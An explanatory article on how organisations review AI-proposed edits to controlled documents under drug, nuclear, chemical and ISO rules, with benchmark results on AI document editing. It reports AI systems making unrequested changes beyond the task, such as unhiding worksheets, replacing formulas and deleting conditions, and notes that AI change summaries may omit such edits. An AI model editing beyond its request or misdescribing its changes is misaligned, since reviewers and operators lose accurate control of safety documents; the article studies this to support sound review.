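# Human review of AI-proposed edits to controlled documents, and how the work of review grows with volume

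## Controlled documents, change approval and AI-proposed edits

A controlled document is one that people may use only in its approved revision and change only through a recorded approval. Drug makers, nuclear operators and aviation firms control their working instructions this way because staff act on them, and a wrong figure can lead someone to set equipment incorrectly. Some AI developers now keep their safety commitments under similar rules. A proposed change goes to one or more qualified reviewers, who check it for correctness, and then to an approver, who has the authority to put it into force. One person may do both jobs.

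An AI-proposed edit is a change to a controlled document that an AI system has drafted and that has no force until a person approves it. AI systems can now draft a great many of these edits, each in seconds, but reviewing them still takes a qualified person's time. An organisation that speeds up drafting without adding reviewers can soon have more proposed edits than its reviewers can read.

### What makes a document controlled

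Document control requires an owner, a numbered revision, a record of approval, and a way to take old copies out of use. Four Rivers Nuclear Partnership (FRNP), the contractor closing down a former uranium-enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky, has published rules that cover all four.

In FRNP's *Document Control Process* (2026), the owner decides that a document is needed and answers for its content. The US Department of Energy's standard *Configuration Management* (2003) also makes the owner responsible for keeping the content current. The standard, written long before AI drafting, tells sites to limit how many documents they control because control takes resources.

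Every document posted in the Paducah system has a unique number, a title, a revision and an effective date, and the opening pages of each procedure include a log of past changes with their dates and approvers. Anyone who revises a document must start from the master file held by the document-control staff, not from a copy in a private folder. An AI system that drafted edits from a folder of old downloads would break this rule. Workers must check an earlier printout against the current version before reusing it, and holders of official copies who keep a superseded one must mark it as superseded. FRNP also has a status for documents that are approved but not yet implemented, and the older version stays in use until the new one takes effect.

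An operating procedure is a clear example of a controlled document. FRNP's *Developing and Maintaining Performance Documents* (2026) requires workers using the strictest class of procedure to read each step before performing it, perform it as written and in order, and mark it off before going on. These rules protect against memory lapses but much less against wrong instructions, which a worker following the rules will carry out.

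A drug specification lists the tests that a material or finished medicine must pass, with an acceptance limit for each. Raising an impurity limit from 0.1% to 1.0% changes which batches reach patients. The quality unit, the group with legal authority to approve or reject a drug manufacturer's procedures and specifications, decides on such a change. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule *§ 72.152 Document control* similarly allows only authorised personnel to release documents for spent-fuel storage.

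An AI developer's safety framework can be a controlled document too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models, reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body of trustees. Anthropic commits to publishing each new version by the day it takes effect and to recording the differences in a change log.

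### One change from request to release

If a plant replaced a pump with one that must run for thirty seconds before the operator opens its outlet valve, the starting procedure would need one more step. At Paducah, the change would begin with a written request. The responsible manager could accept it, reject it with a written reason, or hold it until the next full revision. This step catches unnecessary changes. It also limits the effort spent on changes, because FRNP treats an approved request as authorization to work on the change.

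The manager then classifies the change as editorial or technical. An editorial edit changes wording or layout without changing what the reader must do or any value or limit. A technical edit changes an action, value, limit, sequence, condition or responsibility. FRNP makes nearly the same distinction between "non-intent" and "intent" changes. Its non-intent list covers spelling and grammar, new job titles, contact details, renumbering, and minor clarifications that don't add or delete steps or alter how the work proceeds. Any other change counts as an intent change.

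A non-intent change skips the hazard analysis and the trial at the equipment, and it can go to as few as two reviewers. Energy Department guidance also allows sites to exempt editorial changes from further safety-question review, according to EFCOG, a group of contractors that run the department's sites. Calling an edit editorial is therefore a safety judgement, and people can get it wrong or disagree about it. In February 2026 FRNP processed a correction to its table of who approves policies as a non-intent change, although its own definition counts a modified responsibility as an intent change. The correction may only have fixed an error that everyone had already noticed, but the one-line log entry is too brief to confirm this.

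The next step is impact assessment, which catches correct edits that would leave a related document wrong. The subject matter expert or the writer searches for other documents that the change affects. For the pump, these might include an alarm-response sheet and a training module that describe the old starting sequence. The manager decides whether those documents need a hold or have to change on the same day. For technical procedures, someone also checks whether the new step introduces a new hazard. The NRC has its inspectors look for much the same things when a licensee evaluates a change: its effect on safety, the procedures and training it alters, the authorisation it needs, and an expiry date if it is temporary.

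A trained writer drafts the step in redline, a marked-up copy showing both old and new text, and sends it out for review, which typically takes five working days. The reviewers include the expert and someone who represents the people doing the work, plus the responsible engineer if the system is important to safety. They look for inaccurate information, steps that can't be performed as written, conflicts with other processes, and the loss of a commitment made to a regulator. If resolving a comment changes the document's intent, the review starts again. The writer follows up with late reviewers and records "no response" for any who never reply, which causes few problems as long as it is rare.

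Reading a procedure can miss problems, so FRNP normally requires a walkdown for technical procedures, in which someone goes through the steps at the equipment, touching or pointing to each component without operating it. A walkdown could show that the operator at the outlet valve has no clock in view. Nuclear safety staff then examine the final draft for an "unreviewed safety question", meaning a departure from the safety analysis that the plant's permission to operate is based on. Any change to the text after that check requires another one.

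Before approval, the expert and a training specialist decide whether workers need instruction in the new step. The manager signs the revision and sets an effective date that leaves time for any training, so that workers know about the change before the new procedure reaches them. On that date, the document-control staff post the new revision, move the old one to a history file and notify the organisations that use the procedure.

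### How a short edit can matter more than a long one

In a second invented example, a procedure contains this step: "Valve V-12 should be closed by the operator once a pressure of 2.0 bar has been reached in the receiving tank." An AI system instructed to improve clarity proposes: "Close valve V-12 when receiving-tank pressure reaches 20 bar." The edit changes the pressure from 2.0 to 20 bar, which exceeds the tank's 6 bar rating.

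The new sentence is better procedure writing. FRNP's human factors guidance calls for short, active, imperative steps, and the old sentence was none of these. But the new one drops the decimal point, so an operator who follows the step exactly will keep the valve open while the pressure rises past what the tank can hold. Because the redline replaces the whole sentence, the changed number appears among a dozen changed words, and a reviewer who expects only better wording may miss it.

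Under FRNP's definitions, changing a safety limit is always an intent change, but this edit will be classified that way only if somebody notices the number. If it keeps its "clarity" label, it skips the hazard analysis and the walkdown, where a worker facing a gauge that stops at 10 bar would probably have objected. The expert, the manager and the later document checks could still catch it.

An edit that renumbers every section of a sixty-page procedure marks every page of the redline, but operators do nothing differently as long as the cross-references still point to the right places. A site that allots review time by the length of the redline would spend its hours on the renumbering.

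Short technical edits to published safety frameworks can also change what they require. Anthropic (2026) describes version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, as a minor revision that amended a footnote on which attackers one of its security standards covers. The earlier text excluded only the most sophisticated state-controlled insiders. The amended footnote excluded all state-controlled insiders, along with any other sophisticated insiders. The company gave reasons for the change, and they may be good ones.

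A clarification can also be a technical edit. Version 3.0 of the policy had a threshold for AI that compresses two years of AI progress into one, which could mean doubled progress in AI capabilities or doubled researcher productivity. Version 3.1 specified capabilities. Anthropic says on its website that the update did not significantly change the substance, but it says in the policy's change log that the threshold edit involved some substantive changes. Both descriptions are defensible, but an edit that determines what a threshold measures is technical under the definition above. Anthropic revised the same threshold again in version 3.4, in a release that also corrected typos.

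### What changes when an AI system drafts the edit

A person who drafts the pump step has to find out how long the pump must run, and will probably ask the operators how they start it now. At FRNP, the subject matter expert researches the applicable standards, other pending requests and lessons from past events before anyone writes a draft. So by the time a reviewer opens the redline, at least one person has thought about the content.

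That may no longer be true of an AI-proposed edit. The system may have worked from the right engineering documents or only from the old text, and the wording can be equally fluent either way. The reviewer may be the first person to check whether the step is right. This is more work than checking a colleague's edit, so a site that bases its review times on experience with human writers will not have allowed enough time. Comments also become harder to settle. At Paducah, the writer and the expert answer them. An AI system can generate an explanation for its edit, but somebody has to check that too.

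In FRNP's process, a manager agrees that a change is worth making before anyone drafts it. An AI system can also reverse this order by delivering a finished draft first, and it is harder to reject a finished improvement than to decline a request for one. Each edit seems to require little work, because drafting it took almost none and someone else has to review it.

How far this applies depends on how people use the AI system. An author who is already changing a procedure might ask the system for better wording, read the suggestion, and submit the result under their own name. The author knows the equipment and chose the change, and the number of edits stays close to the number of changes people want. An author who accepts suggestions without reading them loses most of this protection. Alternatively, someone might give the system a single instruction, such as putting every step into the active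 voice, and the system proposes hundreds of edits across the whole document set. Nobody asked for any of these edits individually, and the person who wrote the instruction may never have used most of the procedures.

### An invented site with 1,200 edits a month

The following site and its figures are invented. It has 400 operating procedures and three reviewers, each with 40 hours a month for review. At first, staff propose 60 edits a month. Then they connect an AI system to the procedure library and ask it for clearer wording, consistent terms and up-to-date references. The number of proposed edits, including the valve edit, rises to 1,200 a month. If the reviewers read every edit, the average time they can spend on each one falls from two hours to six minutes.

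That volume averages three edits per procedure every month. FRNP allows a document three separate changes before it needs either a full revision or a special approval. It limits the number because reviewers of a change look only at the changed part, while reviewers of a revision read the whole document. A typical procedure at the invented site would reach that limit in a month if each edit went through as a separate change. The site could bundle its edits into fewer changes, but a serious error, such as a lost decimal point, may then be in the same bundle as forty corrected commas.

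Several further terms describe how a site measures and organises this work.

| Term | Meaning | Example at the invented site |
|---|---|---|
| Review capacity | The hours of qualified review available in a period | 120 hours a month |
| Utilisation | Review work arriving in a period, divided by review capacity | 90 hours of arriving work gives 75% |
| Review level | The depth of review assigned to an edit according to what an error in it could cause | A new pressure limit gets a deeper review than a corrected spelling |
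| Screening | The first, short decision on which review level an edit needs | A reviewer spots a changed number in a "clarity" edit and sends it for full review |
| Class approval | Approval of a rule that produces many identical edits, in place of separate study of each one | The approver accepts one rule that updates a department's name in 300 places |
| Detection rate | The share of wrong edits that a reviewer or checker recognises as wrong | A reviewer who recognises 8 of 10 wrong edits has a rate of 80% |
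| Escaped error | An error that passes review and enters the approved document | The 20 bar limit, if everyone misses it |
| Seeded error | A known error placed among edits under review to measure the detection rate, and removed before release | A supervisor swaps two steps in one edit and restores them after the review |

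## Who must approve a change, and what approval requires

The invented site's reviewers might want to skim the harmless edits and study the rest. They may be allowed to, depending partly on what the site makes, because the law specifies who must approve a change in some industries and lets the company decide in others.

### Drug manufacturing

Under section 211.22(c) of the US rules for drug makers, the quality unit is responsible for approving or rejecting all procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. This includes a mixing instruction, for example, but not a canteen rota. The rules are in *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978) on eCFR, the government's online copy of the regulation. The section's wording dates from 1978 and was still current on 7 August 2026, according to eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality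 control unit*.

Section 211.100(a) requires the appropriate departments to draft, review and approve each production procedure, and the quality unit to review and approve it too. This applies to "any changes", with no exception for small ones, so correcting a spelling in a tablet-coating procedure needs the same approvals as changing the drying temperature. For specifications and test methods, section 211.160(a) requires the appropriate department to draft the change and the quality unit to review and approve it.

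The rules are even stricter for a master production record, which holds the formula and complete manufacturing instructions for a product at a given batch size. One person must prepare, date and sign the record, and a second must independently check, date and sign it. Only authorised personnel may change these records in a computer system, so a firm could not let an AI system write directly into the live version.

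For a drug already on the market, a firm must also report some changes to the regulator or get its agreement, which affects how the firm sorts its edits.

### The Purolea warning letter

In a letter dated 2 April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied section 211.22(c) to documents that AI had written. *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026) went to the owner of Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. FDA had inspected the plant from 28 to 30 October 2025.

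The owner told the investigators that she used AI agents to help the firm comply with FDA regulations. The agents had created its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records, and the firm had not reviewed these documents properly, if at all. FDA wrote that a firm using AI to help create documents must review them to ensure they are accurate and comply with the manufacturing rules. It cited the firm's failure to do so as a violation of section 211.22(c).

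The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably makes a product that meets its specification. The owner replied that she hadn't known the law required it because the AI agent never told her. A reviewer could have read everything the agents produced and found every sentence correct, but only one who already knew the rules would have noticed that validation was missing.

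Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time FDA wrote to it. If it resumes and uses AI for this kind of work, an authorised human representative of its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations" from an AI agent. This covers recommendations as well as finished documents, so if a manager asks an AI agent whether a process needs validation, the quality unit would have to clear the answer.

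Most of the letter describes problems unrelated to AI. The investigators saw insects, filth and leaves inside the plant, and a loading door that opened the manufacturing area to the outdoors. Purolea released products without testing them for microbes and relied on suppliers' certificates without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable. Its quality unit had not ensured that anyone reviewed batch records before release. FDA also classed two products, sold for shingles and genital herpes, as unapproved new drugs.

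The case is therefore weak evidence about how well AI systems write procedures. FDA did not identify a wrong value in any AI-written document, and a plant in this condition would probably have received a warning letter whoever had written its paperwork. The letter is good evidence of FDA's position that using AI does not relieve the quality unit of its duty, but it is an agency's view of one firm, not a court ruling or a new regulation. It also gives little guidance to the invented site, which reviews its edits but may have only six minutes for each, because FDA did not say how thorough Purolea's review should have been.

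### The European drafts

In July 2025 the European Commission invited comments on a draft revision of Chapter 4, the documentation chapter of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, and on a draft of a new Annex 22 on AI. The existing Chapter 4 dates from 2011 and requires "appropriate and authorised persons" to approve, sign and date documents that contain instructions. The draft revision adds much more material on electronic documents and data governance.

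Draft Annex 22 would allow AI in critical uses only if the model no longer learns once in service and always gives the same output for the same input. A critical use is one that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The draft would exclude generative AI, including the large language models that draft text, from critical uses. For other uses, trained staff would remain responsible for making sure the output is suitable.

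It is hard to tell which side of this line an AI-proposed edit falls on. A sterilisation temperature plainly matters to patients, but an edit to it has no effect until a person approves it, so a manufacturer could argue that the AI system's impact is indirect. A cautious manufacturer might let the system improve wording but forbid it to change values or limits. That would still leave cases like the valve edit, where a request for clearer wording led to a changed pressure value.

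If a firm tests a model less because a person will check its output, the draft would also require the firm to keep records of the human review and monitor the person's performance as it would for any other manual process. The review might have to cover every output, depending on how critical the process is and how well the firm has tested the model.

A European Medicines Agency workshop in mid-2026 reopened the proposed exclusion of generative AI, so manufacturers should treat the exclusion as unsettled. The existing Chapter 4 applies until a final text replaces it.

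### Nuclear plants

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants*, usually called Appendix B, covers activities that affect the safety-related functions of US nuclear plants. Criterion VI requires authorised personnel to review new documents and changes for adequacy and approve them for release. The organisations that reviewed and approved the original must also review and approve any change, unless the plant's operator designates another responsible organisation.

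The organisations that reviewed the original document must also review each change to it, but the individual reviewers can differ. If the engineer who reviewed a cooling-pump procedure has retired, a colleague in the same department can review the change. If operations, engineering and radiation protection all reviewed the original procedure, all three must review each change, even one that only corrects a heading. If an AI system proposes ten times as many edits to that procedure, each department has ten times as many to review.

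The operator could reduce this work by designating one procedures group to approve editorial edits. Criterion VI sets no qualifications for such a group, but other parts of Appendix B require that staff be trained enough to be proficient and that people who verify safety-related work be sufficiently independent from cost and schedule. A group whose manager earns a bonus for clearing the AI backlog would have trouble meeting the independence requirement. The operator may delegate quality-assurance work to contractors but keeps responsibility for it, so a software vendor's assurance can't replace the plant's own approval.

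Criterion III sets a separate rule for designs, which must be verified by someone other than the person or group that produced them. If an engineer asks an AI system for a design calculation and then checks the answer, it's unclear whether the engineer is the designer or the checker. It is safer to treat the engineer as the designer and have a second person check the work.

Under a further rule, 10 CFR 50.59, a plant determines which changes it can make without the NRC's prior approval.

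### Chemical plants

Chemical plants have more freedom to choose their approvers, because the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lets the employer decide who authorises a change. OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* covers processes that involve large quantities of toxic, reactive, flammable or explosive chemicals. It requires employers to have written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. These must ensure that, before any change, the employer addresses its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any necessary modifications to operating procedures, the time it needs, and the authorisation it requires.

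The only exception is for a "replacement in kind", which OSHA defines as one that satisfies the design specification. That definition is easy to apply to a pump swapped for an equivalent, but harder to apply to a sentence. An employer could reasonably argue that moving a comma changes nothing the rule covers. But OSHA did not exempt editorial edits, so the employer would have to show that the edit was only editorial.

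Employers must also certify every year that their operating procedures are current and accurate. If the invented site came under this rule and accepted all its AI-proposed edits, it would make 14,400 changes a year, or 36 per procedure on average. Whoever certified the procedures could rely on the earlier reviews only if those reviews had been good enough to find errors.

The rule requires the employer to record safe upper and lower limits for conditions such as temperature and pressure, and the operating procedures must be consistent with those limits. A reviewer who compared the valve edit with the recorded limit for the tank would see at once that 20 bar was wrong.

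### General quality systems

Many companies outside these industries follow ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management, and medical device makers commonly follow ISO 13485. Under the 2015 edition of ISO 9001, an organisation that creates or updates a document must ensure appropriate review and approval for suitability and adequacy. The organisation may choose the approver.

A new edition of ISO 9001 came out on 16 September 2026. The American National Standards Institute's *ISO 9001:2026* describes the revision as mostly editorial improvements and clarifications that keep the fundamental requirements, so the approval duty is probably much the same. The certification body DQS reports in *ISO 9001 Revision 2026* that the standard deliberately has no specific requirement on AI and leaves organisations to decide how to address it.

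The change most relevant to AI drafting may be in clause 6.3, on planning changes to the quality system. The 2015 edition already had a clause 6.3 on planning changes, and ANSI describes the requirements as reinforced, so LRQA's *ISO 9001:2026*, a certification company's guide to the 2025 draft, overstates the case by presenting the clause as new. LRQA expects organisations to evaluate the purpose, impact, resources and effectiveness of a change before making it. Connecting an AI system to 400 procedures is arguably a change to the quality system. An auditor could ask the invented site whether, before switching the system on, it had considered where the extra reviewer hours would come from.

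ISO 13485 is stricter about document changes. Each change must be reviewed and approved either by the function that approved the original or by another designated function with access to the relevant background information. A reviewer who receives only an AI-generated redline doesn't have that information. The 2016 edition will stay unchanged until April 2030, according to TÜV NORD's *ISO 13485:2016 reconfirmed* (2026). It also has legal force in the United States, where FDA incorporated it into its device regulation from 2 February 2026, according to the trade site MedDeviceGuide.

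### AI developers' safety frameworks

AI developers largely choose who approves changes to their own safety frameworks. Anthropic, for example, gives this job to its board. The laws that now cover these frameworks are mostly about publishing them.

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required companies that train the largest AI models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, publish and follow a safety framework. They must review the framework at least once a year, and it must describe how they update it and what internal governance ensures that staff carry it out. A company that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law does not designate who must approve the change.

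A company therefore has to decide which modifications are material. Anthropic's two descriptions of its threshold edit show how difficult that can be. Under California law, a developer that judged a similar edit immaterial would not have to publish a justification. The classification matters less at Anthropic, which has committed to publishing every version.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows the California approach and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers that sign it agree to keep a change log explaining how and why they updated their framework, with a version number and date for each change. They also agree to give the EU's AI Office each update within five business days of confirming it, and to assign responsibility within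 the company for overseeing serious risks.

These duties help outsiders find a bad change after the company has adopted it, but they do much less to prevent one, which is the main purpose of approval in a drug plant or a nuclear plant.

### Who may draft a change

Only the US drug rules specify who drafts a change.

| Document | Who approves a change | Who drafts it |
|---|---|---|
| US drug production procedure | The appropriate departments and the quality unit | The appropriate departments |
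| US drug specification or test method | The quality unit | The appropriate department |
| US master production record | A second person independently checks and signs; quality-unit duties also apply | One person prepares and signs |
| US nuclear document affecting safety | The organisations that approved the original, or a designated replacement | Not specified |
| US procedure for hazardous chemicals | Whoever the employer authorises | Not specified |
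| ISO 9001 document | Whoever the organisation chooses | Not specified |
| ISO 13485 document | The original approving function, or a designated one with the background information | Not specified |
| AI developer's safety framework | Whoever the company chooses | Not specified |

In the Purolea letter, FDA treated AI as a possible aid and objected to the missing review, not to AI drafting itself. If a production department asks an AI system for a redline, corrects it and submits it as its own, the department has drafted the change in the ordinary sense. That is harder to say when a central IT team runs one instruction across the whole procedure library, because the production department may not know about the edits. A firm could solve this by having the department adopt each edit before the quality unit sees it, but that takes more reviewer time.

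The drug rules also suggest that software can't be the approver. Under section 211.68(c), automated equipment can replace one of the two people who do certain checks, such as weighing ingredients or calculating yields, if one person checks that the equipment worked properly. The eCFR's list of eligible checks does not include approving procedures or giving the second signature on a master production record.

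### Does the signer have to have read every word?

None of these approval rules specifies how thorough a review must be or defines "review" in terms of reading. Reviewers facing 1,200 edits a month need to know what their signatures mean.

On a strict reading, a qualified person must read every changed word before the change takes effect. The drug rules best support this reading. The quality unit must review "any changes" to production procedures, and FDA's demand at Purolea covered "any output" from an AI agent. The rules explicitly allow representative sampling for other tasks, such as testing incoming ingredients and checking labels on finished packages, but Section 211.100 has no such allowance for changes to procedures. Appendix B likewise requires review of documents "including changes", and sets no minimum size for a change.

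On a risk-based reading, every change needs approval, but the depth of review can depend on what an error could cause. Criterion II of Appendix B supports this directly, because it requires control over activities affecting quality to an extent consistent with the equipment's importance to safety. The drug rules have a narrower equivalent in section 211.68(b), which ties the degree and frequency of checks on a computer system's inputs and outputs to the system's complexity and reliability. Supporters of this reading can also point out that the eCFR calls for a "100-percent examination" where some firms must examine every label but has no such phrase for procedures, so what the drafters left out can support either side.

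Section 211.68(b) is weaker support than it first appears, because it was written for the accuracy of data going into and out of computer systems and does not replace the quality unit's separate duty to approve procedures. It would also justify more checking of an AI system whose reliability the firm hasn't established, as may well be the case at a site that has just connected one.

The rules differ on whether the signer must personally read the edit. Section 211.100 gives the duty to review and approve to the quality unit as a group, so one member can read the edit closely and another can sign. Criterion VI similarly gives the duty to organisations in a nuclear plant. For a master production record, however, the second person must independently check the record before signing it, and it's hard to see how that person could check a changed instruction without reading it.

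For other documents, the risk-based reading seems reasonable as long as it changes only the depth of review. A quality unit could review a corrected job title for two minutes and a new pressure limit for two hours, and it would still have reviewed both. Releasing unreviewed edits is much harder to defend, even if a sample of similar edits contained no errors. The approach also depends on sorting edits correctly by risk, because a mislabelled one like the valve edit could get only two minutes of review.

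A drug maker that adopts the risk-based reading has to put it in writing, because section 211.22(d) requires the quality unit to have written procedures for its work and to follow them. If the procedure allows a two-minute review for editorial edits, it should state what the reviewer checks and what the signature confirms. An FDA inspector can then compare the signed records with the procedure, and a reviewer who signed 300 such edits in an hour would have to explain the pace.

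## The errors a reviewer must look for in AI-proposed edits

A written review procedure has to list the errors that reviewers should look for. The table gives the main kinds, with invented examples.

| Kind of error | Example | What a before-and-after comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Changed value | "2.0 bar" becomes "20 bar" | The changed number |
| Dropped step or warning | A shortened start-up sequence loses the line "Check that the drain valve is closed" | The deleted line |
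| Weakened obligation | "The operator shall isolate the pump" becomes "should isolate the pump" | The changed word |
| Unrequested change elsewhere | Someone requests a new phone number on page 2, and the AI system also rewrites an alarm response on page 9 | The change, if the comparison covers the whole file |
| Invented reference | A new line sends the operator to procedure OP-317, which does not exist | The new line, but not that OP-317 is missing |
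| Contradiction with another document | The procedure now has the pump run for 30 seconds, but the training module still has 10 | Nothing about the training module |
| Required element that was never there | A tank-cleaning procedure has no test for toxic gas before anyone enters | Nothing |

Reviewers can easily underrate an edit that weakens an obligation. In many controlled documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, so changing "shall" to "should" is a technical edit that lets the operator skip the action.

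### What a comparison can and cannot show

A redline that compares the proposed file with the approved master will show any changed value, dropped step or weakened obligation, but the reviewer still has to notice it, which gets harder as the number of edits grows. An AI system's own summary of its changes is a poor substitute for the redline because it may omit changes nobody requested.

An edit can make the requested change correctly and also delete a condition that should have stayed. In *The Last Mile Is the File*, Wu and Wu (2026) tested three AI agents on 170 tasks that involved editing office files. One task required a new deadline of 30 days after acceptance. An agent inserted the deadline but deleted the existing requirement that the invoice be compliant. A reviewer who checked only the new deadline would have approved the edit.

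Unrequested changes can also affect parts of a file that don't print. On the 50 easiest tasks, Wu and Wu found that OpenAI's Codex made every requested change, but in eight spreadsheets it also made a hidden worksheet visible. In another task, the tester reported that an agent had replaced a formula for an average with its current result. The average was correct, but it no longer updated when the source data changed. The old and new workbooks would look the same on paper. If a plant used such a workbook to calculate a chemical dose, the dose would be wrong the next time somebody changed the concentration.

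AI systems often change more than they need to, at least in computer code. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted small errors in 400 short programs, so they knew the smallest possible repair for each. One program needed only a one-line repair, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. The program passed its tests with either repair. Across 50 combinations of model and settings, the average repair changed about 20% more of the program than necessary. When the researchers told the models to keep as much of the original as possible, the excess fell to about 13%, and the share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. A site could try the same instruction on its procedures, although a procedure has no automatic test to confirm that the repair still works.

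When a proposed edit cites another document, such as OP-317, the reviewer has to open it and read the cited section. The document may exist, but the section may say something different from what the edit claims.

Contradictions are harder to spot because the conflicting text may be in a paragraph the redline doesn't mark. In one of Wu and Wu's tasks, an agent changed a rule so that a flight delayed by 15 minutes or more counted as late, but the file's summary and timeline still described a 15-minute delay as on time. Giving the AI system the whole document may not prevent this. *LEDGER* (2026) reports an average consistency score across six models of 56% when the models received the full document, and 76% when software also tracked which passages depended on each other.

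Comparing the edited document with the original cannot reveal a required element that is missing from both, as with process validation at Purolea. To catch such an omission, the reviewer needs a list of requirements from another source, such as the regulation or the plant's safety analysis.

### How DELEGATE-52 measures damage to documents

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements of what AI systems do to existing documents. The Microsoft researchers built a test called DELEGATE-52 and ran it on 19 language models. It covers 52 professional domains, from accounting and crystallography to recipes and music notation.

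Checking an edited document normally requires a correct version to compare it with, and writing thousands of correct versions would be very expensive. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing each editing task with its reverse. In the accounting example, the model first splits a charity's ledger into files by type of expense. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it is given the files and told to merge them back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would restore the original exactly, so any difference between the merged ledger and the original is damage the model introduced.

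Each original was a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model also received some related documents that it didn't need. Laban and colleagues ran ten of these round trips in a row, for a total of 20 interactions, and scored the document after each round trip.

Each domain has its own scoring program, because general measures of similarity, including ratings by another AI model, were much worse at tracking the differences that mattered. The recipe program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, and weights them 40%, 40% and 20% in the score. A recipe loses many points if 200 g of butter becomes 800 g, but none if it becomes 0.2 kg, because the amount is the same.

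The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, lost an average of 25% of the content over 20 interactions. The average loss for all 19 models was about 50%. These losses include content that was still present but wrong. The table shows, for six of the models, the share of runs that dropped at least 10 points in a single round trip.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Runs with a 10-point drop by interaction 2 | By interaction 20 |
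|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 6.5% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 13.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 13.9% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 18.5% | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 14.9% | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 77.2% | 96.4% |

GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after two interactions, but GPT 5 finished nearly 16 points lower. A short trial of an AI system may therefore be a poor predictor of the state of a document after many edits.

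The last two columns matter more to a reviewer than the averages. Typically, the models restored a document almost perfectly in some rounds, then lost 10 to 30 points or more in one, rather than accumulating small mistakes. Laban and colleagues attribute at least 80% of the total damage to these large drops. A run of clean edits therefore gives a reviewer limited grounds for trusting the next one.

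The type of damage also changed as models improved. Among the weakest models, 70 to 73% of the loss came from deleted content, which a reviewer might notice because the document gets shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6, deletion accounted for only 22 to 27%. Most of their damage was wrong text that looked complete, like the 20 bar limit.

Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and the models' final scores fell by an average of about 6 points. GPT 5.4's score fell from 71.5 to 68.3. The researchers describe their setup as basic, and the models often wrote out files directly when they could have used code to make precise changes. A well-built editing tool might produce much better results.

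### How far those results apply to a controlled edit

A 25% loss does not mean that a quarter of edits are wrong or that the invented site should expect to lose a quarter of its procedures. The main DELEGATE-52 test had the model write out the whole edited file at every interaction, which put every line at risk each time. If an AI system only proposes a replacement sentence and ordinary software inserts it, the AI system cannot damage the rest of the page. An agent that opens a procedure and saves a new version of the file is closer to the test. A site should find out which of these its AI system does.

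Some direct evidence suggests that local edits are safer, but it is weak. In nearly 15,000 round trips with GPT 5.2, Laban and colleagues found lower scores on tasks that involved splitting and merging files, and higher scores on tasks that involved manipulating short pieces of text. The correlations were below 0.1 in magnitude, so the type of task explained less than 1% of the variation. The number of operations made a clearer difference, with average scores falling from 94.0% on tasks with one operation to 82.6% on tasks with five. This is a reason to ask for one kind of change at a time.

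Longer documents also scored much lower. In a smaller experiment with GPT 5.4, Laban and colleagues varied the length of five documents. After 20 interactions, the score was 91.4 at 1,000 tokens and 59.9 at 10,000. Ten thousand tokens is perhaps 7,500 words, and many operating procedures are longer than that.

The other big difference is that nobody reviewed and corrected the documents between edits during the test, so each error stayed in the file and later edits built on it. In a controlled process, a reviewer sees every edit before it takes effect, so the score after two interactions is the better guide to what the reviewer will see. Even that score covers two edits, a change and its reversal, and doesn't show which one caused the errors.

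The later scores become relevant again if reviewers miss errors, because the AI system then makes its next edit to a text that already contains them. At three edits per month, an average procedure at the invented site would go through 20 edits in less than seven months.

In *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a reply to the discussion of the paper, Microsoft describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with limited human checking between steps, and argues that production systems can reduce the damage with verification and specialised tools. That is plausible and fits the difference between the test and a controlled process. But the reply gives no measurements of a production system, and Microsoft sells AI tools for office documents.

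The test may score some models too generously, because a model that carries out only part of an instruction has less to reverse. Laban and colleagues had another AI model check about 12,400 steps, and it classified 16.7% as only partly carried out. The test also requires edits that have an exact reverse, so it leaves out requests like "improve the wording", which is the sort that produced the valve edit.

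### Error rates in newer models

DELEGATE-52 tested models from March 2026 or earlier, and scores were rising fast. A November 2024 version of GPT 4o finished with a score of 14.7, and 16 months later GPT 5.4 finished with 71.5. Newer models have since been tested on other editing tasks, which are closer to changing one thing in a file.

*WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI agents on 642 editing tasks in Microsoft Word. A typical task is to make a word bold, merge table cells or insert a chart and label it. Claude Opus 5 completed 87.1% of the tasks correctly, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 66.7%. Three people who did the same tasks averaged 82.8%.

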